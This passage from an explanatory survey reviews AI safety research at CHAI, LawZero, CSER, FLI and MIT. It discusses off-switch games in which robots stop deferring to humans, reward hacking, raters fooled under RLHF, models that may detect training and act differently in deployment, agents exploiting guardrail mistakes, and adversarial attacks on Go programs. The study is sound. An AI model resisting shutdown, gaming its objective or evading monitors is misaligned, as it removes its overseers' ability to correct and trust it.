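If the robot would eventually learn what people want, they lose little when it stops asking. But if all its theories are slightly wrong, as with a robot that considers only kinds of office supplies, it will become confident in a wrong answer and no longer have a reason to listen. The objection is therefore most serious when Carey's also holds.

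Russell replied that engineers do know how to build machines that play assistance games, though not yet with deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems. He also rejected the complaint that CHAI had merely replaced the problem of writing down human values with that of writing down a rule for learning them, arguing that someone who can't find the square root of a trillion-digit number in his head still makes progress by writing a correct algorithm for square roots. Finally, he maintained that the machine would let itself be switched off, because it would start by considering a very wide range of possibilities and narrow them only gradually.

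Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he said this doesn't help with shutdown, since a machine with a slightly wrong rule will learn the wrong thing and then pursue it. His argument about shutdown seems stronger than Russell's. Russell's third reply works only if the machine's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that for a machine that acts in the real world.

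### Smaller departures from the model

Other researchers, several of them at CHAI, found that deference can also fail without any programming error. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, then doctoral students at the centre, changed the assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time. They first let the game run for 100 rounds. When the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to shut down, the robot correctly learns that the proposal was bad. But it has 99 rounds left and another idea to try, so it stays on for the next round. Adding a "wait" button solves this, because the human can then reject one proposal without ending the game, and the robot can take "off" to mean she wants nothing more from it.

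Freedman and Gleave then considered human error and the burden of asking for permission. People judge long plans badly, so a robot that proposes long plans has more reason to ignore their answer. It could ask about each small step instead, but a household robot that asked permission before touching every mug would be almost useless. Freedman and Gleave noticed that their disobedient robots mostly paused or looked for more information, and rarely went ahead with the action the human had just rejected. They thought this near-obedience might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and called for research on how to define it.

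Asking often benefits the robot only slightly, so even small imperfections can make it the worse choice. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth notes that asking may no longer be the best choice if Rob sometimes mishears the answer. With these numbers, booking at once is better if Rob mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

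Neth also questions whether machines will always choose to learn. The theorem assumes that the robot maximises its average result and is certain that it will revise its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact revision is often too hard to compute, and a sensible machine would allow for errors in its own reasoning. Someone might also deliberately build a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a machine sometimes avoids evidence that could mislead it.

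The most surprising of these results came from CHAI itself. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows, which is least plausible for the powerful systems that worry people most. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, removes that assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her assistant knows which version the available code suits, but they can't share what they know.

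| Her version | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average can rise to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best assistant therefore sometimes runs code without asking the human, even when she is perfectly rational, because doing so benefits her.

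Garber and colleagues proved that the obvious remedies, telling the human more or the assistant less, can each make the assistant defer less often in some games. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can have the same effect. They assume the assistant shares the human's interests, so it is not harmful. But a human who wants a reliable off switch has to give up some of the assistant's benefit, and she cannot count on better information to restore it.

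### Treating instructions as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to the objective that a designer writes down, which the robot treats as a clue to what the designer really wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) states the key assumption that designers tend to choose objectives that lead to good behaviour in the setting where they train the robot. In other settings, the objective may reveal little about what the designer wants.

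Suppose a designer rewards a delivery robot for speed and tests it only on dry streets, so she never penalises driving through floodwater. A conventional robot would drive through a flood if that were faster. A robot using inverse reward design works out which true goals could have led her to write the same instructions. Driving through floodwater is harmless under some of those goals and disastrous under others, so a cautious robot takes another route or asks her.

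*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the original experiments reduced reward hacking, in which a machine scores well on its written objective in a way the designer did not intend. The method therefore exists in working form as well as in theory, but it needs a list of possible true goals and a starting probability for each. A goal that nobody thought to include causes the same problem as in Carey's games.

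### Beating superhuman Go programs

The work on Go was independent of the work on assistance games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. It did not play Go well in any ordinary sense, but its moves led KataGo to make serious blunders.

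The same attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could also learn it and beat the programs consistently without a computer's help. The core weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

This is a demonstration, and its main result is easier to check than anything else described here because anyone who knows Go can replay the published games. It shows that a system can outplay every human on average and still fail badly against an opponent who looks for its weak points. That matters for catastrophic AI risk because an excellent average record might lead people to trust a powerful system. The experiment does not show how often such weaknesses occur outside games or how to fix them.

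CHAI deserves only part of the credit. Five of the eleven authors, including Russell, were at Berkeley, and FAR AI, a separate nonprofit, hosts the games. But the work grew out of an earlier project at the centre, which Russell included in the 2020 report. In that project, Gleave and others found similar failures in programs that control simulated bodies.

### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) exponentially reduced the computation required in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but published examples still had fewer than 20 possible goals.

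Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A human wants to build a particular house, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. The two share a score, which rises by one point for each block correctly placed or removed and falls by one for each mistake.

PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, failed. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even with adjustments, the assistant built only about 7% of the house. The researchers concluded that PPO had to learn what the human wanted and how to help simultaneously, using a very noisy signal.

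AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and the program plans from these predictions. Training it also requires a realistic simulated human. To build one, the team recorded 18 building sessions by five people and combined imitation of their moves with some planning. The resulting simulated builder was about as fast as the real ones.

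They then compared the result with two assistants trained in ways modelled on how companies train language models. One predicts the human's next move, like autocomplete. The other also imitates an expert human helper. The table gives averages for work with the simulated human on houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions the human needed | Share built by the assistant |
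|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also rated the new assistant more helpful than the one that imitated an expert, giving it 3.1 out of 5 compared with 1.7, while an expert human got 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than when they built alone. When someone removed a block from a wall that the assistant had built too high, it responded by removing the other extra blocks.

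This is the best evidence that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with one trained through the imitation stage that comes before RLHF, because they could not easily apply full RLHF, the method they hope to replace, to the game. They also measured how much the assistant helped but did not test whether it would accept being switched off. The experiment therefore supports CHAI's claim that its approach makes better assistants, but CHAI's claim about control still rests on the theory and its disputed assumptions.

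*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell again co-authored, gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for games that a human and an assistant repeat many times. In each round, the human has a private preference and acts, and the assistant sees only her action before responding. With just ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible strategy pairs.

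Their methods guarantee that in the long run the pair will earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held belief about the limits of computation is false. The pair approaches the 63% level slowly. Playing 10,000 times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall to a tenth, or to a hundredth if the players agree on a code beforehand.

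The guarantee requires the human to follow a prescribed algorithm as well, which real people won't do. It also assumes that the person's preferences don't depend on what the assistant does, so it leaves out a danger Russell has stressed, that a machine might change what people want to make them easier to satisfy.

### Has CHAI replaced the standard model?

Russell wrote in 2020 that the new model "must become the normal approach within the mainstream community". CHAI has not met that standard. Five years later, Laidlaw and colleagues, working at Berkeley with CHAI funding, still called RLHF part of the "dominant paradigm" for training assistants and asked why assistance games "remain a poorly studied method". Ananthakrishnan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that computing and learning good strategies for such games had been unexplored, although they also cited earlier algorithms that worked well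 in practice.

The 2020 edition of Russell's textbook, which almost 1,500 universities use, explains the new model's principles and most of the centre's technical papers up to that point. But Russell is an author, so the book's contents are not independent evidence that other scientists were persuaded.

Mainstream AI development moved some way in the direction Russell wanted. With RLHF, developers no longer have to write down the whole objective by hand. But RLHF lacks the second of CHAI's three parts. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, it gives an assistant little reason to stay uncertain about what the user wants or to ask a clarifying question, and it can reward an assistant for fooling the people who rate its answers.

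The centre's most original results are theoretical, and several show where its own proposal fails. The Go and Minecraft experiments are demonstrations. The centre has produced fewer practical tools, and these are mostly useful to other researchers. They can apply inverse reward design to small problems, and the Minecraft team released its code, its trained models and a test for comparing assistants.

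Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched a way to train language models with this approach. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model, given the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the user, and would often do better by asking questions. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge. This plan would bring assistance games much closer to the systems that companies sell, but it would also make the judge's standard of success the assistant's real goal. If that standard were wrong, the designers would face Carey's problem again.

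## What has Yoshua Bengio's turn to AI safety produced?

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is meant to have no goals at all, whereas CHAI's researchers try to make a machine safe by leaving it unsure about the goal it should pursue. Since 2023, Bengio has developed his idea from a blog post into a detailed design with a theorem about its safety. LawZero has also published a careful experiment, but on ordinary language models rather than the system it proposes.

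### From a blog post to an institute

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, Bengio admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings. He had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find the fixes. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out.

Bengio published the first version of his alternative in the blog post *AI Scientists* in May 2023. He worried that an AI system with goals may create subgoals that people do not want, even if its makers chose the original goals to serve human needs. In a later post, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he wrote that he was looking for the strongest possible guarantees because so much was at stake. He began working on what became LawZero in the spring of 2024, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying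 to save the world from AI* (2026).

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) followed with the full proposal in February 2025, four months before LawZero's launch. Its authors worked at Mila and several universities. The central idea is therefore older than the institute, as it was at CHAI.

Bengio and his co-authors argued that the most serious danger comes from combining great intelligence with agency, the pursuit of goals by acting on the world. They thought a system could be intelligent without having agency if it only explained what it observed and estimated probabilities. Such a system could understand a liar well enough to predict his lies without having any reason to lie itself. They proposed using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions of AI agents, and help people build more powerful AI safely. They made this case without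 equations, so it was a research plan and not yet a result.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the plan into a mathematical design. Its main component is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign after combining broad starting assumptions with all the training data. No computer can calculate this exactly for such a wide range of questions, so the predictor learns to approximate it. The design has four steps:

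1. A program rewrites the training data. It records measurements, the results of computations and mathematical proofs as facts. It records almost everything else as something that somebody claimed, with the source and the date.
2. The predictor learns to explain these records. Whenever a source claims X, it must consider "X is true" as one possible reason for the claim. A second component, the Explainer, suggests which other unstated facts might matter.
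3. Training moves the predictor's probabilities towards the ideal ones for this fixed set of data. It never rewards or penalises the predictor for what happens in the world after it answers.
4. Separate code decides what to do with each answer. This code includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it seems too dangerous.

Suppose ten websites say that a vitamin cures colds. A language model trained to continue text learns to repeat the claim. The predictor would instead receive ten records of a website making the claim and compare possible explanations for them. The vitamin might work, the websites might be selling it, or nine of them might have copied the first. The predictor would also use measurements from clinical trials as evidence. A user could then ask about the statement "this vitamin cures colds" and get an estimate of whether it is true, rather than of what people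 usually say.

The rewriting is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people. Bengio and colleagues think today's models can pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the text they imitate, and that RLHF then rewards them for pleasing their evaluators. The new design treats a threat in a novel only as evidence about what a novelist wrote.

The third step matters most for safety. Suppose the predictor forecasts oil prices, and engineers keep whichever version is most accurate in the market. They might keep a version whose forecasts move prices in the predicted direction. Under the design, engineers therefore may not choose between versions based on what happens after deployment. They may add those events to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records. The predictor can still estimate what its answers would cause, and the guardrail relies on these estimates.

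Some forecasts change the events they describe. If an influential system gave a bank a 5% chance of failing, depositors might leave their money there and the bank would probably survive. A forecast of 95% might start a run that destroyed it. Either forecast could turn out to be accurate once published, so someone has to choose between them. The design leaves this choice to the separate code, which must follow written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), an early paper that builds on the design, proposes a way to make the choice that leaves no discretion.

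The guardrail compares what would happen if the system released an answer with what would happen if it stayed silent. In each case the predictor estimates the probability *p* of a harm that the designers have described in ordinary language. The guardrail withholds the answer when

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α,

where the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and α is a limit that the designers choose. If an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the difference is about 0.7. It is also about 0.7 if the risk rises from one in a million to two in a million. For rare harms, the rule therefore depends on how many times more likely the harm becomes, however small the risk was to begin with.

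### The safety theorem

The same predictor gives the answers and judges whether they are dangerous. A predictor with a hidden goal could therefore get harmful answers past the guardrail by underestimating their risk. The theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor that does this, whether or not it has anything like a goal.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a second limit, compared with a system that never answers. In simplified notation, they prove that

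probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, when predictors' internal settings are random, they can be sorted into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups. *C* is the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

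The proof takes a few lines. At any point in training, the predictor belongs to one of the groups. The dangerous share of that group is at most *C* times its share before training, so at most *C* × *R*. Averaging over all the groups gives the same limit. The limit applies at every step, so it covers predictors that are still far from the ideal answers. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once one accepts that *C* has a limit. The difficult part is showing that *C* and *R* are small, which they argue for but do not prove.

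Their argument about *R* concerns harms that no single wrong answer is likely to cause. One of their examples is a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of many users, even though the predictor is supposed to block its dangerous replies. For this to happen, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 people. If 1% of predictors made each of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all of them would be 10<sup>−20000</sup>.

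In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio compared this to winning a game of Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, the chance of winning is 10<sup>−200</sup>.

People and programs do win at Go, because they learn from winning and losing. According to the argument about *C*, the predictor never gets a comparable signal. Training rewards it for explaining the data and does not directly push it towards the rare dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by coincidence, if some property that makes a predictor more accurate also tended to make it dangerous.

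### Are dangerous predictors really rare?

The chatbot example is much weaker than its tiny number makes it seem. One network makes all 10,000 judgements, so a single flaw, such as rating any kind-sounding reply as trustworthy, could cause thousands of errors. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the dangerous share could be close to 1%.

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. This protects the theorem, but it means the example no longer supports a tiny *R*. They also concede in an appendix that the rarity can disappear if the harmful errors are of a kind common among equally accurate predictors.

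The design partly protects against a predictor that learns to trust kind words, because it requires a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm. A crude habit of this kind would make the predictor inaccurate on those questions, and further training should correct it. This works less well for a subtle habit that affects only a few kinds of question.

A second objection is that a network may develop goals of its own during training, even if nobody rewards it for having them. It might then give accurate answers only because accuracy serves those goals for now. Bengio and colleagues reply that, whatever the cause, a predictor would have to mislead people in a coordinated way to cause serious harm, and they argue that few predictors at any level of accuracy would do this.

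But this claim is harder to defend for accurate predictors than for random ones. Random networks almost never predict the world well, so nobody can collect a sample of highly accurate ones and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither *C* nor *R* can be computed directly in practice. They suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but the search could miss some, so finding none would not prove the claim.

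A third objection is that a network's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Alignment researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio said in the talk that he had not fully solved it. He argued that with enough data and computing power, the predictor's confident answers will be true, although it may sometimes answer "unknown" when it has the information to give a better answer. He thinks this is enough for safety, because a cautious system can avoid acting whenever the predictor's answer is uncertain.

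In the 2026 design, the Explainer also outputs the facts behind an answer in ordinary language so that people can inspect them. Training checks whether these explanations are consistent with the predictor's other answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network may still contain information it cannot express in words.

An audience member asked which part of the plan was most likely to be difficult, and Bengio chose the meaning of these unstated facts. The predictor might use "X is true" in a slightly different sense from the one people intend. He had reasons to think this would not happen but could not rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the predictor understands such statements the same way an ordinary language model does.

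Another questioner asked about attackers who plant false information in the training data. Bengio answered that the rewriting program would record such text only as a claim from a particular source. That would help against false statements on websites, but the 2026 paper does not rule out an attack on the program itself.

Critics might also object that a system without goals could not compete with agents, which can run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues answer that the separate code can do these things while the predictor only estimates probabilities. This would make the whole system more useful, but it would also make it an agent, and the theorem does not cover that agent's safety.

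### What the theorem leaves out

The most important missing piece is a method for rewriting the training data. Bengio and colleagues state what the rewriting program must achieve but do not provide an algorithm. They would treat even the statements in a published scientific paper as claims rather than facts, so the data would contain few plain facts outside mathematics and the experimental sciences. They assume that the predictor will still learn to judge whether statements in other fields are true, and propose testing this assumption by checking whether its answers stay consistent when a question is paraphrased or translated.

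The theorem also measures harm by what a perfect reasoner would expect from the available data. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is toxic, the perfect reasoner will miss the danger too, so the predictor does not count as dangerous for missing it. The theorem does not cover isolated honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose α is 0.1 and the guardrail releases 100 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of the same harm by 0.09. If these increases added together, a risk of one in a million would become about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and say designers must check or assume that the total stays acceptable.

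An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), tested several guardrails in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose between actions, some of which could kill it. A guardrail that used Bayesian estimates prevented every death when the limit on the estimated probability of harm was strict, but the agent often died when the limit was looser. Even a "cheating" guardrail, which knew the true rules of the game, allowed many deaths when the limit was 10%. This is unsurprising, since an agent that takes a 10% risk at every step has a 65% chance of dying within ten steps.

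The most serious omission concerns agents, because LawZero wants to use the predictor first to check their actions. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare holds only if nothing steers training towards them. But a capable agent could search for harmful actions that the guardrail would wrongly classify as safe. The program that beat KataGo found its winning moves through this kind of search, although nothing in KataGo's training had rewarded losing. In his talk, Bengio said that designers would also have to build agents that do not exploit the guardrail's mistakes, and that he had plans for this, but the 2026 paper leaves the problem to future work.

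LawZero's announcement of the theorem, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), lists several of these limits and says that the argument is not an absolute guarantee. It also claims "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That could be true only of the predictor, because the guardrail trades accuracy for safety whenever it withholds an accurate answer that seems dangerous.

The theorem is useful mainly because it separates how common dangerous predictors are from how strongly training favours them, two questions that people often treat as one. Researchers can now investigate each question, but they cannot yet use the theorem to calculate how safe a real system is.

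### Can language models tell when someone disturbs them?

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports LawZero's main experiment, which tested whether language models can detect random changes to their activations, the numbers they compute internally as they read. The current version covers eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while an earlier version covered models with 8 to 32 billion.

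The researchers disturbed a model's activations in two ways while it read a sentence. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each activation. The researchers then asked the model multiple-choice questions about what had happened.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of two sentences did we disturb? | With a strong enough disturbance, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right |
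| Did we disturb this sentence? | No model said yes more than 12.6% of the time when nothing had happened; most said yes at least 66% of the time for the strongest dropout and 95.9% for the strongest noise |
| Was it dropout or noise? | Only two models, both from the Qwen family, became steadily more accurate as both kinds of disturbance grew stronger |
| Was it dropout or noise, after some labelled examples? | Most models improved, and three averaged more than 75% |

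Fornasiere and colleagues checked whether models would pick a disturbed sentence whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked something easy, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly at the disturbance strengths used in the later tests. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions unrelated to the disturbance, and found that it did not just push the models towards saying yes.

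The evidence that models can name the disturbance is less consistent. One of the two Qwen models, Qwen3-32B, almost always answered "dropout" and recognised even the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. When the researchers renamed the options "masking" and "jitter", the model had little initial preference and recognised noise up to 86.7% of the time. They also tried 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", and none produced the same pattern. This suggests that the two Qwen models connect the disturbance with the meaning of the words, though the researchers could not explain how.

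The result matters for safety because some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. A model that could sense dropout might work out that it was in training, behave as its developers wanted, and then behave differently once people were using it. Fornasiere and colleagues call this ability "training awareness".

The study did not show that any model behaves this way. According to its technical documentation, none of the eight models had encountered either disturbance in training, and the experiment did not test whether sensing dropout changes what a model does. Many recent models also train without dropout. The study therefore makes a useful if modest contribution by identifying a possible problem before anyone has seen it cause harm. It does not test Scientist AI, but it supports Bengio's view that people cannot simply trust how today's models behave in training.

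In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed this study, the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview of Scientist AI. None of the three reports a test of a trained Scientist AI. The page is incomplete, since it omits the paper with the theorem.

### How far did Bengio's research change direction?

One way to measure a scientist's change of direction is to classify their papers by a fixed rule, and a reasonable one is to count a paper as safety research if the main question in its abstract is how to find, measure or reduce harm from AI, regardless of the authors' institute.

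| Bengio's papers on LawZero's programme, 2025–26 | Main question | Safety research? |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | How to get the benefits of AI without dangerous agents | Yes |
| The non-technical overview of Scientist AI | How to separate understanding from goals | Yes |
| *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* | Whether training could produce a dangerous predictor | Yes |
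| *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise* | What models can detect about their own activations | Borderline |

The last paper is borderline because its abstract mentions safety only as an implication. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which passes the test but summarises other people's research.

This classification shows that LawZero works on what it promised to work on, but not how much Bengio's own laboratory changed direction, because an AI safety institute would produce safety papers anyway. Measuring that change would require applying the same rule to everything he and his students at Mila published before and after 2023. The conference count that placed Mila second for safety papers does not measure it either, since Mila is much larger than Bengio's group.

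There is better evidence that his methods changed less than his purpose. The 2026 paper cites a 2022 paper he co-wrote, on learning causes and effects from data, as an early implementation of its training approach. It also compares the Explainer to a method for language models that he helped publish in 2024. Bengio already worked on teaching neural networks to weigh many possible explanations, and he now applies that expertise to safety. This probably helped him produce a detailed design quickly. It may also have made him more confident than other researchers would be that the Bayesian approach can work on a large scale.

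### Forty people and a deadline in 2027

LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July 2026, according to Patriquin. Its co-president, Sam Ramadori, thought it could reach 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. Ten of the theorem paper's 16 authors listed LawZero as an affiliation, as did all six of the activation experiment's authors. Two technical papers and an overview are a small output for 40 people, but LawZero was a year old and some of its staff were trying to build a product.

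In July, LawZero had not yet decided what that product would be. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that developers could attach to existing models, and one executive thought LawZero might later build a complete alternative to ChatGPT. As of November, the guardrail was still due to come first, according to Be Giant, so it will probably be part of the demonstration planned for 2027.

The demonstration's relevance to the theorem will depend on how LawZero trains the predictor. The 2026 design rules out starting from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. Training a capable predictor from scratch would take a lot of computing power, and Ramadori was asking the Canadian government to help pay for it. Adapting an existing model would be a quicker way to meet the deadline, and Bengio and colleagues say it could provide evidence for their approach,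 but the safety argument would not cover the resulting model.

An informative test would compare the guardrail with an ordinary language model doing the same job with the same amount of computing power. It would have to include agents that try to get harmful actions past both. If Scientist AI blocked more of these actions without stopping more harmless ones, LawZero would have a practical result, even if nobody had yet worked out *C* or *R*.

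## What came of the moves by Rees, Tegmark, Hinton and Aaronson?

Russell and Bengio each built an institute around a technical idea of their own. Rees, Tegmark, Hinton and Aaronson made different kinds of moves, which led to very different kinds of work.

### Governance research at Cambridge

Artificial intelligence is one of four research areas at CSER, the centre Rees co-founded. Most of CSER's best-known AI work is governance research, written with large groups of outside authors.

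Shahar Avin of CSER and Miles Brundage of Oxford led the 26-author report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It described how AI could make existing attacks cheaper and new ones possible, and urged researchers to consider misuse before publishing. A year later OpenAI, whose staff had helped write the report, delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. The report may have encouraged that decision, but people at OpenAI were already thinking about misuse.

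The University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at ‘hardware’ to ensure AI safety, say experts* mentions two later outputs. One recommended a global "red team" of hackers, who would attack AI systems to find their flaws, and rewards for people who discover biased algorithms. Many of the same authors had already suggested such rewards in 2020, and Twitter ran a contest of this kind in 2021. The researchers may have influenced Twitter, but software companies had paid outsiders to find security flaws for years, so Twitter could easily have thought of the contest without them.

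The other, from 2024, argued that chips and data centres may be the best targets for AI policy. Chips are physical objects that governments can count, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The argument is useful, but governments had partly anticipated it. In October 2023, a US executive order required reporting for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

None of these three involved building or testing an AI system. Technical safety research seems to have been a small part of CSER's work, and the centre was not among the four largest contributors in Riedel and Deibel's database. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) had separate headings for publications and for engagement with policymakers and industry, with academics and with the public. This focus on engagement fits its founders' aim of making their subject respectable. It also makes the research hard to evaluate,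 because officials rarely record which report changed their minds, and CSER can claim only part of the credit for a report with 26 authors.

### What FLI's first grants bought

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. Tegmark's institute, FLI, ran the programme. CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers, announced that most of the money would go to technical research. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million. FLI chose 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015) in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that sum.

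Most of the grants were small. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reports that the largest, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. The other 36 teams therefore received about $150,000 on average, or $50,000 a year if spread over the programme's three years. Open Philanthropy remarked that many of the projects cost less per year than a single graduate student.

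After 18 months, FLI reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers and that recipients had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. If the teams had spent half the money by then, each paper had cost about $80,000, close to the rough figure for CHAI. Neither figure measures the quality of the papers. Some work could count for both institutes, because Russell was a recipient and his group's first papers on assistance games appeared during the grant.

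Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer, tried to judge the projects themselves. He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed promising and would probably not have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and they might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy also reviewed the first-year reports of eight projects that would not have been funded without its contribution. Six had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

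Dewey had low confidence in these judgements because he had not studied the projects in depth. His assessment was also not independent, since he had helped FLI run the programme and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. That makes its main criticism more believable, namely that Open Philanthropy had become more worried that applicants would relabel their existing research as safety work and carry on as before. A prominent funder with new money gives researchers an obvious reason to do this.

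One of the smallest grants shows that cheap projects could matter. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $49,310 from FLI, enough for about a year of part-time research. In 2016 her group helped survey 352 machine learning researchers about when machines would outperform people, and writers on AI forecasting still cite the results. The survey was not technical safety research, though, and its forecasts are only experts' guesses.

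### Tegmark's laboratory

Tegmark's research at MIT is separate from the grants. His group moved towards interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and formal verification (proving that a program does what it should).

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked whether a language model's activations differ when it reads true and false statements. They gave models simple sentences about subjects such as the locations of cities, and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the true from the false. A direction found with one subject often worked for another. They then changed the activations along such a direction as the model ran, which made it treat false statements as true. This second experiment matters because the pattern found in the first could have been a by-product that the model never uses.

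*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) built on the result and explained why a direction learned from plain sentences can fail on sentences containing "not". The models also represent whether a sentence is negated, so a reliable detector has to separate truth from negation. This is strong uptake, because a later team reused the method and improved it. The method is still some way from a lie detector, because recognising that Paris is not in Japan is much easier than recognising that a model is deliberately misleading someone. Tegmark's group shares credit for the original result with Samuel Marks, who was at Northeastern University.

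A second project tried to turn neural networks into programs that people can check. Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, trained small networks on tasks such as adding binary numbers. Their software, MIPS, simplified each network, reduced its internal states to whole numbers, searched for formulas that reproduced its behaviour, and wrote the result as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which wrote programs in the usual way, solved 30.

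This approach is attractive because people have tools for proving things about ordinary code and hardly any for large networks. Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made the broader case in 2023. Their paper *Provably Safe Systems* proposes that a powerful AI would write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a simple checker that people trust would verify the proof. People would not have to understand or trust the AI that wrote the proof.

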